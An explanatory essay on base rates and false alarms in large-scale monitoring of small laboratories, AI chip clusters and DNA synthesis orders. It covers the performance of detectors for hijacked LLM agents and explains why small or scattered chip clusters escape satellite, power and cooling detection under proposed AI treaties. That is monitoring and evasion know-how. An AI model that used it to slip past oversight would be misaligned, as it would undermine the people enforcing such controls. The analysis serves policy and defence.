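# False alarms and base rates in monitoring millions of small laboratories and devices

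## Why most alarms are false when the target is rare

A room with a few benches and a freezer can be used for vaccine research or for work on a biological weapon, and the two look the same from outside. The same is largely true of a machine shop, a rack of computer chips or an account with an AI company. Governments and companies that want to find the dangerous projects therefore gather information on many laboratories, machines, orders or accounts, score each for suspicion, and look more closely at those with high scores. Nearly everything they monitor is innocent. There are perhaps a handful of dangerous projects among millions, and nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

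Even a very good detector will raise mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. Statisticians and psychologists call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. False alarms create work for a monitoring programme, because someone has to tell them from the real ones by asking for records, interviewing staff or inspecting the site. As the things worth watching get smaller and more numerous, the programme may have to choose between searching a great many innocent people and missing the threat, though how stark that choice is depends on a few rates.

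### The arithmetic of a million laboratories

The *monitored unit* is the site, room, machine, order or account that the system judges suspicious or not. The *base rate* is the share of all monitored units that are dangerous projects. The *detection rate*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of dangerous units that raise an alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless units that raise one. *Precision* is the share of alarms that come from dangerous units.

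Suppose a country has 1,000,000 small laboratories, 10 of which are dangerous, and a monitoring system with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The system flags 9 of the 10 dangerous laboratories and about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the roughly 10,009 alarms are real, so the precision, which is the share of alarms that are real, is about 0.09%. More than 99.9% of the alarms are false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%. The two percentages differ so much because the first is a share of the alarms and the second is a share of all harmless laboratories.

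The same count works for any population. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The numerator is the share of all units that are dangerous and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and raise one. When b is 1 in 100,000, the term for harmless units is far larger than the term for dangerous ones, so raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases the precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%.

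To reach a precision of 50%, the system can raise only as many false alarms as true ones, which here means 9 false alarms among 999,990 harmless laboratories, or a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 111,000. In general, half the alarms are real when f equals d × b / (1 − b), which is almost exactly d × b for a rare target. Since d cannot exceed 1, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than about the base rate if an alarm is to be at least as likely true as false.

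Bayes' rule also has an odds form, which is easier to remember. The prior odds, before any test, that a given laboratory is dangerous are 10 to 999,990, or 1 to 99,999. The likelihood ratio measures how strong an alarm is as evidence. It is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the alarm, about 1 to 1,111. If a second test with the same likelihood ratio also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the odds are multiplied by 90 again, to about 1 to 12.

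| Precision wanted | False alarms allowed (with 9 true ones) | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 1 in 1,100 | 1,010 |
| 10% | 81 | 1 in 12,300 | 11,100 |
| 50% | 9 | 1 in 111,000 | 100,000 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 900,000 |

In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculated the likelihood ratio needed by the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and Pollanen estimates that existing tools achieve roughly 2 to 6. At a base rate of 1%, the required ratio is 99. Monitoring the million laboratories requires about a thousand times that. Pollanen also proves that rescaling a tool's scores cannot help, because it doesn't change the order of the cases and therefore doesn't change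 the likelihood ratio at each cut-off.

### Why "99% accurate" says so little

A claim of 99% accuracy usually means that a test is right for 99% of the people who have a condition and 99% of those who do not. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies such a test to a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, even though the test is as accurate as claimed. This is because healthy people so outnumber sick people that the 1% of healthy people who test positive are a far larger group than the 99% of sick people who do.

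An accuracy claim is even less informative if accuracy means the share of all verdicts that are correct. The system in the running example gives the right verdict on 99.0% of laboratories. A system that never raised an alarm would score higher, at 99.999%, while detecting no targets.

An alarm is still informative. It raises the probability that a laboratory is dangerous ninetyfold and narrows the search from a million laboratories to about ten thousand, while keeping nine of the ten dangerous ones. Any single laboratory that raises no alarm is very unlikely to be dangerous, since only one of the roughly 990,000 in that group is. But an agency that exists to find dangerous laboratories still needs to find that one.

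Measured systems behave as the formula predicts. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, Welsh police ran facial recognition on about 170,000 people around a football final in Cardiff in 2017. The software flagged 2,470 of them as persons of interest, and 2,297 of the flags were wrong. The false-alarm rate, about 1.4%, was slightly worse than the imaginary laboratory monitor's, but the precision was 7%, nearly eighty times higher, because the base rate was higher. At least 173 people on the police's lists were in the crowd, or about 1 in 1,000.

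More recent measurements come from software that monitors AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for signs that an attacker has hijacked them. Researchers often rate such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. With the threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks, it gave 12 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. At a base rate of 0.1%, which is still far above 1 in 100,000, the calculated precision (the share of alerts that are true) was 0.4%.

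### From computer intrusions to terrorist plots

Axelsson studied software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches about 10 records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000, twice that of the dangerous laboratories. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

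He then compared this requirement with published tests. Detectors that flag anything unusual had false-alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to what he required, but in one large evaluation their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. The paper therefore suggests that detection can work even when the target is rare, provided someone already knows quite precisely what the target looks like. That condition is a serious limitation for anyone searching for a new kind of weapons project.

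After the attacks of September 11, 2001, people began applying the argument to counterterrorism. In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, a March 2006 essay for *Wired*, the security expert Bruce Schneier assumed a system that sifts a trillion e-mails, calls, purchases and other events a year for 10 real plots. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would produce a billion false alarms for every real plot. In *How to Not Catch Terrorists* (2007), he kept the same error rates but assumed a billion "possible plots", only one of them real, which lowered the figure to 10 million false alarms per real plot.

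The hundredfold gap comes entirely from what he chose to count. A false-alarm rate of 1% per e-mail describes a very different system from one of 1% per suspected plot, and any police force would combine the evidence on each person before opening a case. In the talk *Information Awareness*, David Jensen, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, similarly objected that most technical critiques of data mining rested on simplistic assumptions about the data, the classifiers and the design of the whole system. In his simulation, a more realistic design did substantially better on both accuracy and privacy. This is a fair criticism of the billion-to-one figure. But we cannot learn from a simulation of a hypothetical system what false-alarm rate a real one would reach, and the bound from Bayes' rule applies to the combined judgement just as it does to the single e-mail.

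In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Jonas and Harper (2006) argued that rarity also makes a good detector hard to build. Card companies can train a fraud detector on many thousands of known frauds a year, but major terrorist incidents happen only once or twice every few years, and each is planned differently, so there is little data to train a detector on. In some ways this is a more serious problem than the higher share of false alarms that rarity causes in any given detector.

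Jonas and Harper's main example is a list that the data broker Hank Asher drew up in the days after September 11. It named 1,200 people in the United States whom he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were among the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper treat the list as a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong. By the odds form it did extremely well, since five hits in 1,200 names from a population of 300 million imply a likelihood ratio of about 66,000. But as they rightly stress, Asher made the list after the attack, when everyone knew who the attackers were and how they had worked, so it is poor evidence of what anyone could have done in August 2001. K. A. Taipale (2007) answered the Cato paper in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, arguing that counterterrorism still needs predictive tools.

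### When a low precision is acceptable

Most people accept a smoke detector that is nearly always wrong, because a false alarm over burnt toast can be checked with a glance at the kitchen. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses similar reasoning to explain why the body's defences, such as panic and pain, so often fire without need. If a response gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds the loss from responding divided by the loss from the harm. An animal that can use 100 calories fleeing to avoid losing 10,000 should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. At that threshold, 99% of its flights will be false alarms.

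Under this rule, a precision of 0.09% justifies checking every flagged laboratory as long as a check costs less than about 1/1,100 of the harm it would prevent. That condition is easy to meet when the harm is catastrophic. The critics of data mining accept the principle. Schneier allows that data mining works against card fraud, where a false alarm leads to a phone call to the cardholder, and Jonas and Harper note that direct marketers are wrong about more than 90% of the people they write to, at a cost of perhaps a dollar each.

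Fewer than 1% of automatic alarms from non-residential buildings turn out to be fires, according to London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms*. Someone in the building can check an alarm by looking around, but the brigade has to send a fire engine, and it still went out to automatic alarms 47,500 times in 2025. Since October 29, 2024, it has not attended daytime automatic alarms at most non-residential buildings unless a person calls to confirm a fire, which is in effect a quick second test, as ITV News reported in *London Fire Brigade to stop attending most automatic alarm callouts* (2024). It still goes at once to homes, hospitals, schools and sites that store large amounts of dangerous substances, where a missed fire would do the most harm.

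False alarms have serious consequences in lie-detector screening. CBS News reported an example from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), in which 10 spies work among 10,000 employees. A setting that catches eight of the spies also fails about 1,600 honest people, while a stricter one fails only 39 honest people but catches just two spies. The council wrote that an employer who relies on the looser setting must either stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal staff, or pay for long investigations to find the few real threats. The looser setting's precision is about 0.5%, more than five times the laboratory monitor's 0.09%. Whether 0.09% is tolerable therefore depends on what a check does to the laboratory.

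### How many dangerous laboratories are there?

The figure of 10 in the running example is an assumption. Axelsson acknowledged that his figure of two intrusions a day was also an assumption. He called his probabilities subjective and asked for measurements. The base rate of secret weapons projects is even harder to measure because there may be few or no confirmed cases. If there are none, we can only set an upper limit on the base rate.

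Suppose that inspectors pick n laboratories at random, examine each thoroughly, and find nothing. If the true base rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets out for medical trials. For small p, this limit is very close to 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, trace this "rule of three" to papers of 1981 and 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who might claim a complication rate of zero. After 100 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be 3%.

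For rare targets, the ceiling on the base rate falls slowly as clean inspections accumulate. Three hundred clean inspections still allow a base rate of 1%, or 10,000 dangerous laboratories in a million. Lowering the ceiling to 10 laboratories would take about 300,000 clean inspections by the rule of three, or nearly 260,000 after adjusting for the large share of the population inspected. These figures assume that a thorough inspection never misses a dangerous project. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how hard the researchers looked. If inspectors recognise only half of the dangerous projects they visit, the ceiling doubles.

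Following up every alarm may be a cheaper way to set an upper limit on the number of dangerous laboratories, but the limit depends on the detection rate, which is also a guess when there are no real cases to test against. If the rate were 90%, two dangerous laboratories would both escape only about once in a hundred times, so 10,000 alarms that all proved false would be strong evidence that there was at most one.

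Uncertainty about the number of dangerous laboratories affects precision much more than workload. If there is 1 dangerous laboratory instead of 10, precision falls from 0.09% to 0.009%; if there are 100, it rises to 0.9%. In both cases investigators still face about 10,000 alarms, because nearly all of them come from harmless laboratories, which one can at least try to count.

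## How the number of things to watch grows as they get smaller

Harmless units are easiest to count when they are large. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Only a small fraction of these enrich uranium. As of 2023, the Global BioLabs project at King's College London had identified about 50 working maximum-containment laboratories. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that the world had about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts (MW).

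The figures for smaller units are estimates, and some are only guesses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate the world's stock of leading AI chips at 20.2 million. Nobody has a worldwide count of ordinary biology laboratories, and there is no public count of benchtop synthesizers, the desk-sized machines that make DNA in the owner's laboratory.

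| Monitored unit | Number worldwide | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-containment laboratories | about 50 | count, 2023 |
| Data centres above 100 MW | 110–225 | estimate, 2023 |
| Companies selling gene-length DNA | about 200 | estimate |
| Nuclear facilities under international monitoring | over 700 | count, 2025 |
| Data centres above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | estimate, 2023 |
| Ordinary biology laboratories | unknown | no count exists |
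| Benchtop DNA synthesizers | unknown | no public count exists |
| Leading AI chips | about 20 million | estimate, 2026 |
| Gaming graphics cards | probably hundreds of millions | guess |
| Households | about 2 billion | rough estimate |

The million laboratories of the running example are therefore a round number and could be wrong by a lot in either direction.

The units being watched can get smaller in two ways. A monitoring agency can subdivide what it already watches, so that a building becomes twenty rooms and a customer becomes fifty orders. This multiplies the units without adding people, and the agency can always recombine the evidence before it opens a case, much as Schneier's trillion events reduced to a billion possible plots. The agency can also lower the size at which it starts to watch, because smaller laboratories or computer clusters have become capable of something dangerous.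 This adds people whom nobody was watching before, and regrouping the evidence won't remove them. The second kind of growth is the harder problem, and AI chips are the best example to study because people have both estimated the numbers and proposed thresholds.

### Why the count climbs so fast

Small sites are more common than large ones mainly because more people can afford them. Pilz and Heim estimate that a typical 20 MW data centre costs $100–200 million to build, excluding the computers. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip in 2023 and 2024, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

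A power law often describes such populations reasonably well. If N is the number of sites of at least size s, then

N = C × s^(−a)

where C is a constant and the exponent a sets how steeply the count rises as the size falls. With a = 1, a tenfold cut in size gives ten times as many sites. With a = 0.5 it gives about three times as many.

Pilz and Heim estimate that there are about 140 data centres above 100 MW and another 400 or so between 10 and 100 MW. Lowering the size threshold from 100 MW to 10 MW therefore raises the count almost fourfold, which makes a roughly 0.6. Lowering it further, to 0.1 MW, brings the count to between 10,000 and 30,000, for an exponent of about 0.8 over that stretch. Over the whole range a is about 0.7, so each tenfold cut in the threshold multiplies the number of sites by about five. The estimates are uncertain, and the exponent below 10 MW could be anything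 from 0.4 to 1.

These figures cover data centres of every kind, most of which do little AI work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 AI systems, and Scher and colleagues fitted a power law to that dataset. But it leaves out any system with less than 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. The leader in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, so a new system needed roughly 2,000 to be included. The dataset also covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. It is a decent guide to the number of 10,000-chip clusters but a poor one for clusters of 16 chips.

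Despite that warning, working out what a power law would imply is still useful. The calculation assumes that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents (an amount of computing power equal to that many H100s), that the exponent is 0.7, and that the largest site has a million H100-equivalents and the smallest has 16. For the sites to add up to 20 million, C must be about 141,000. The third and fourth columns below follow from these assumptions. The second comes from Pilz and Heim, assuming one kilowatt per chip.

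| Size in H100-equivalents | Data centres of any kind with the same power or more | AI sites this large or larger | Share of all AI chips in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110–225 | 36 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 335–1,325 | 215 | 78% |
| 1,000 | no estimate | 1,100 | 91% |
| 100 | 10,000–30,000 | 5,600 | 97% |
| 16 | no estimate | 20,000 | 100% |

About 1% of the sites hold nearly four fifths of the chips, which follows from an exponent below 1. Real data are similarly lopsided. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 large American sites account for about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI also found that five companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's public database listed 75 sites in August 2026, according to its *AI Data Centers*. In *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that by December 3 the database covered 46% of the world's AI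 computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, and warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

It is therefore easy for a programme to cover most of the chips but very hard to cover most of the sites. Whether covering most of the chips is enough depends on how many a dangerous project needs. If it needs 100,000, the programme has only a few dozen sites to check. If it needs 16, monitoring the larger sites, which hold 97% of chips, would still leave the remaining 3%, or 600,000 chips, unmonitored. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

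### Where proposed AI agreements would start to watch

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft treaty would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, are joined by a fast enough network or work on a job together. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a recent rack-sized server, is over the limit.

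The draft's limit of 16 H100 chips is a compromise. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an undeclared cluster just below the limit is too slow to be of much use for a banned run. Few private individuals own that many chips. The paper also acknowledges that the limit isn't lower partly because a lower one would be so hard to enforce. It describes clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find and those of 10,000 as probably easy, but detection as unclear at 1,000 and very difficult below 100.

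Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only three specify how large a set of hardware must be before monitoring or licensing begins. Two of these express the limit in operations per second, which can be converted to a number of H100s at about 10^15 operations per second each.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing begins at | AI sites above the line |
|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | about 1,000 H100s | 1,100 |
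| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) | about 100 H100s | 5,600 |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 20,000 |

The site numbers come from the power-law illustration and are only as reliable as its assumptions. Exponents of 0.6 and 0.8 would put between 10,000 and 40,000 sites above the lowest threshold. Below that threshold, the same curve gives about 120,000 sites with at least one H100-equivalent but fewer than 16, though it is even less reliable in that range. Gaming cards, each worth a fraction of an H100, would add to the total.

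Even 20,000 sites is nearly thirty times the number of nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors. Most owners would presumably declare their clusters, since the treaty would require it and declared clusters could still do permitted work, so the search would be for the rest. Scher and colleagues would start with the largest, monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the remainder within two years. For single chips, they put "never" in the timetable. The most useful methods also change with cluster size. They rate satellites very useful for clusters of 10,000 chips, but for clusters of 16 they rate neither satellites nor electricity data as any help. At that size, the most useful tools within a country, besides compulsory reporting, are payments to owners who hand chips in, sting operations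 and surveillance of the black market.

According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability about threefold each year, and the size limit would have to fall at the same rate to keep the same assurance. With an exponent of 0.7, that alone would slightly more than double the number of sites above the limit each year. After three years, a limit of 16 H100s would have fallen to 0.6 of one H100, which is about the level of good gaming cards. The need to keep lowering the limit is one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict AI research as well as chips. The stock of chips is also growing. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

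### Small and scattered collections of chips

A developer who cannot hide one large cluster might use many small ones. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that this will work, and that training a large model across many sites will lose little efficiency. Under this assumption, which they call pessimistic, any inspection regime must reach small data centres as well as large ones. They still conclude that, with a serious effort, states could within a few years verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute. They are much less hopeful about verification for mobile devices that run AI, such as weapons.

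Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about small sites, but the two reports disagree less than they appear to. An international agreement has to ensure that known chips do nothing forbidden, that new chips end up in known places, and that no existing chips remain hidden. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about the first task, where inspectors can install equipment in known buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that smaller clusters make this task more expensive but not fundamentally harder, and they say much the same about tracking new chips, because so few factories can make them. They find only the search for hidden chips intractable. If tracking from the factory worked perfectly, that search would have to succeed only once, at the start of the agreement.

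Of the 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million can be traced to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a more thorough effort would still leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. A million chips could make up 10 clusters of 100,000 or more than 60,000 clusters of 16.

### Smaller units also look more alike

A large site is easy to spot as well as rare. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the visible signs of an AI cluster change as it shrinks, starting with its cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents turns about 10 MW of electricity into heat, and its operator usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove it. The building covers only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small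 building stands out.

A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents uses air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers, and these chillers look the same as those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container, with cooling units like the packaged air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier shows the same break. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The result therefore supports the general pattern more than the exact figure of 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

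Electricity use also becomes less distinctive as clusters get smaller. AI clusters draw a high, flat load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. At 10 MW, the other customers with such a load are aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals, other data centres and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the country. An analyst could check all the sites in these categories. At 100 kW, the load is typical of a mid-sized business with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations, and the United States alone has millions of those. The signal also weakens over time, because a given amount of computing power needs less electricity as chips improve. Chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

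Small sites also employ fewer people, generate less paperwork, make smaller purchases and attract less attention from neighbours and newspapers. The same is probably true in biology. A maximum-containment laboratory needs special air handling, a building permit and a trained crew, while a bench with a freezer and an incubator looks like any other bench in the building.

The two effects multiply. When the size limit falls from 10,000 chips to 100, the number of data centres of all kinds rises perhaps fortyfold, while the number of places that look like a possible target from outside rises about a thousandfold, from perhaps a few thousand to several million. The power-law exponent is about 1.5 for the look-alikes, about twice the 0.7 for data centres. The look-alikes are the population that matters to a monitoring agency, because it has to rule out everything that its instruments cannot tell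 from a target.

### From one million units to a hundred million

The running example had 1 million laboratories, 10 of them dangerous. Suppose that dangerous work becomes possible with less equipment, so the agency has to watch 10 million smaller workplaces, and later 100 million, which is a little under the number of households in the United States. There are still 10 dangerous projects, and the detector still catches 90% of them and flags 1% of harmless workplaces.

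| Units watched | Base rate | False alarms | Precision | False-alarm rate at which half the alarms are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 in 111,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | 0.009% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 0.0009% | 1 in 11 million |

The detector is as good in the last row as in the first, but it checks a hundred times as many harmless units, so it raises a hundred times as many false alarms. To keep false alarms at 10,000, the agency would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with ten million units and 0.01% with a hundred million.

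The number of dangerous projects may grow beyond the ten assumed so far. If smaller workplaces can do dangerous things, more people are able to do them, and some may try. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the number of actors able to break an AI agreement to grow as the size limit falls. Suppose the dangerous projects multiply as fast as the workplaces do, to 1,000 among a hundred million. The base rate then stays at 1 in 100,000 and the precision at 0.09%, instead of falling as they do in the table. But the investigators still face a million false alarms, and a detector that misses one project in ten now misses 100 projects instead of one.

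The assumption that the detector works equally well on smaller units is more doubtful, and it is optimistic. If the signs of danger fade as units shrink, a threshold low enough to catch nine in ten dangerous projects will flag a larger share of harmless units. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, a hundred million units would produce three million false alarms, and a stricter threshold could reduce that number only by missing more dangerous projects.

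## Why harmless laboratories and devices set off alarms

The examples so far have taken the false-alarm rate as given. Its causes matter because a monitoring agency can prevent some false alarms with better instruments, but others only by learning more about the people it monitors.

A *random false alarm* comes from noise or chance resemblance, as when a detector reports a dangerous virus that isn't there. In an *innocent match*, the virus is there, but the laboratory has a legitimate reason to work with it, such as making a vaccine. False alarms can also come from combining many attributes, because a laboratory may match a dozen entries on a long list of suspicious signs by coincidence, even though each match is real.

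Repeating a test clears most random false alarms but few innocent matches. In the running example, a second independent test raised the odds that a flagged laboratory was dangerous to about 1 to 12. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms were innocent matches. The second test would clear all but 90 of the 9,000 random false alarms, but it would flag about 900 of the innocent matches again because it would find the same virus. Precision would then be 0.8% instead of 7.5%. Further tests could never raise it above 0.9%, because the ratio of dangerous laboratories to innocent matches would stay at 9 to 1,000.

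### Legitimate orders for dangerous DNA

Biologists order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, written in four letters. Many companies compare each order with the genomes of dangerous microbes before making the DNA. SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation, splits each order into overlapping windows of at least 30 letters and looks for exact matches in a database. The database contains windows from dangerous organisms and predicted variants that might still function, but leaves out any window also found in known harmless DNA.

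In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) ran the system on real orders for more than 150,000 genes and shorter strands from companies in the United States, Europe and China. The orders totaled 67 million letters of DNA, 61 million for biological research and 6 million for data storage. About 96% of the sequences had no match at all. According to the text, 0.86% had a relevant match and the system would have denied 47% of those, or about 0.40% of all sequences. A figure in the paper gives slightly higher shares, with 0.91% flagged and 0.41% denied. Many denials seemed to come from single customers ordering numerous variants of one gene, so the team estimated that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive a first denial.

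The team found no random false alarms. The system flagged none of the data-storage sequences, and every gene it denied was closely related to the hazard it matched.

The journal version, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), reports lower rates for the same volume of DNA, with 0.57% flagged and 0.27% denied. It also counts 30 of the denied fragments, about 1 in 5,000 sequences, as false alarms. These came from unregulated relatives of controlled viruses, or from deliberately made mutants, that were missing from GenBank, a public library of sequences. The 2024 version counted close relatives as correct detections, so the increase from zero to 30 false alarms is at least partly due to a change in definition.

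The journal version still reports zero false alarms from sequences in GenBank, but the design nearly guarantees this because the builders removed every window they found in GenBank's harmless sequences. The data-storage DNA and the 30 unlisted fragments are better evidence of how the system handles DNA that is new to it.

At current volumes, the SecureDNA team expects about 4 wrong denials a day worldwide, along with about 50 denials of legitimate requests for sequences that really are controlled. If one order a year were malicious and the system caught it, about 1 denial in 19,700 would be a real threat. Eliminating every wrong denial would improve that only to about 1 in 18,300. Nearly all the remaining alarms would come from researchers who study dangerous pathogens for good reasons, and better matching can't prevent those alarms. Preventing them requires checking who has permission, so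 SecureDNA lets approved laboratories attach proof of it to an order.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set off an alarm in June 2025 when it ordered three small rings of DNA as reference material for tests that detect mpox and related viruses, according to its paper *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. The company that received the order correctly found DNA from variola, the smallpox virus, and asked NIST to complete further customer checks. NIST then placed the same order with other companies, and nine of the twelve orders in all led to some follow-up before delivery. The other three went straight through because the company did not screen, judged the sequence safe or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer.

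### Why shorter search windows raise more alarms

Most screening programs look for similarity instead of exact matches. They compare an order with both dangerous and harmless sequences to determine which it resembles more. US guidance of 2023 set the screening window at 200 letters of DNA and recommended reducing it to 50 by 2026, because customers can join short pieces into longer ones. Baum and colleagues point out that such programs flag more harmless DNA as the window shrinks.

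A simple model explains why. Two unrelated windows agree at about a quarter of their positions, because there are four letters. In a long window, the share of positions that agree stays very close to a quarter, but in a short one it varies much more. The table assumes that all letters are equally likely and that an alarm requires 80% agreement (100% in the last row). It also assumes that the program compares the 67 million letters of the SecureDNA test with a database of a billion windows.

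| Agreement that raises an alarm | Chance for one pair of unrelated windows | Chance matches expected in the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| 160 of 200 letters | 1 in 10^59 | practically none |
| 40 of 50 letters | 1 in 2 × 10^15 | about 35 |
| 24 of 30 letters | 1 in 2.5 billion | about 27 million |
| 30 of 30 letters | 1 in 10^18 | 0.06 |

Real programs don't apply a flat 80% rule, and real genomes are not random, so these figures are not forecasts. But the last two rows show how SecureDNA can use a 30-letter window without getting too many chance matches. It looks for exact copies, and it recovers some of the tolerance of a similarity search by listing likely variants in advance.

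In a test of screening programs, chance resemblance caused a few false alarms, and many more occurred because the harmless organisms were related to dangerous ones. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*, gave six programs, including SecureDNA, 499 fragments from dangerous organisms and 500 from harmless ones, each 200 letters long. Detection rates ranged from 95.2% to 99.8% and false-alarm rates from 0 to 3.3%. One program flagged a virus that infects only bacteria, because a 63-letter stretch, translated into protein, resembled part of the chikungunya virus.

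However, 17 of the 33 false alarms came from *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain with regulated relatives. The programs flagged K-12 fragments 5.7% of the time and fragments of the other nine harmless organisms 0.6% of the time. A monitor's false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on which harmless organisms or materials it is exposed to. Alarms caused by kinship with a dangerous organism are also easier to fix than innocent matches, because K-12 differs from its dangerous relatives. An earlier version of one program misclassified 138 fragments that all the current versions classified correctly, and it improved after the developers compared their databases.

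NIST has tested DNA companies every month since August 2025. By July 2026 the median detection rate was 96.75% and the median accuracy 97.88%. Half of the graded sequences are harmless, so a company with exactly those scores would have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. But a company can pass with a detection rate above 95% and an accuracy above only 75%, so one that caught every dangerous sequence could flag nearly half of the harmless ones and still pass. This suits a test meant to expose missed threats, but you can't tell much from a pass about how many innocent customers a company will bother.

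### Granite, fertiliser and soil bacteria

Harmless materials also set off physical sensors. After September 11, the United States installed radiation portal monitors, large detectors that vehicles and cargo containers drive through, to catch smuggled nuclear material. *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, counted almost 1,400 of them. Ceramics, fertiliser and granite tiles regularly set them off. Tile and granite can contain natural uranium and thorium, according to Marine Link. Patients who have recently received radioactive medicines can also set off radiation detectors.

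The monitors scan more than 100 million vehicles a year, Hazmat Nation reported, citing a GAO blog post. That is about 270,000 a day. In 2009, GAO wrote that monitors meeting a proposed new standard could produce "hundreds fewer innocent alarms per day". If traffic was similar then, probably at least about 1 in 1,000 vehicles set off a false alarm. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is a tenth of the imaginary laboratory monitor's 1%, but it still means roughly 100,000 alarms a year, and an officer has to clear each one.

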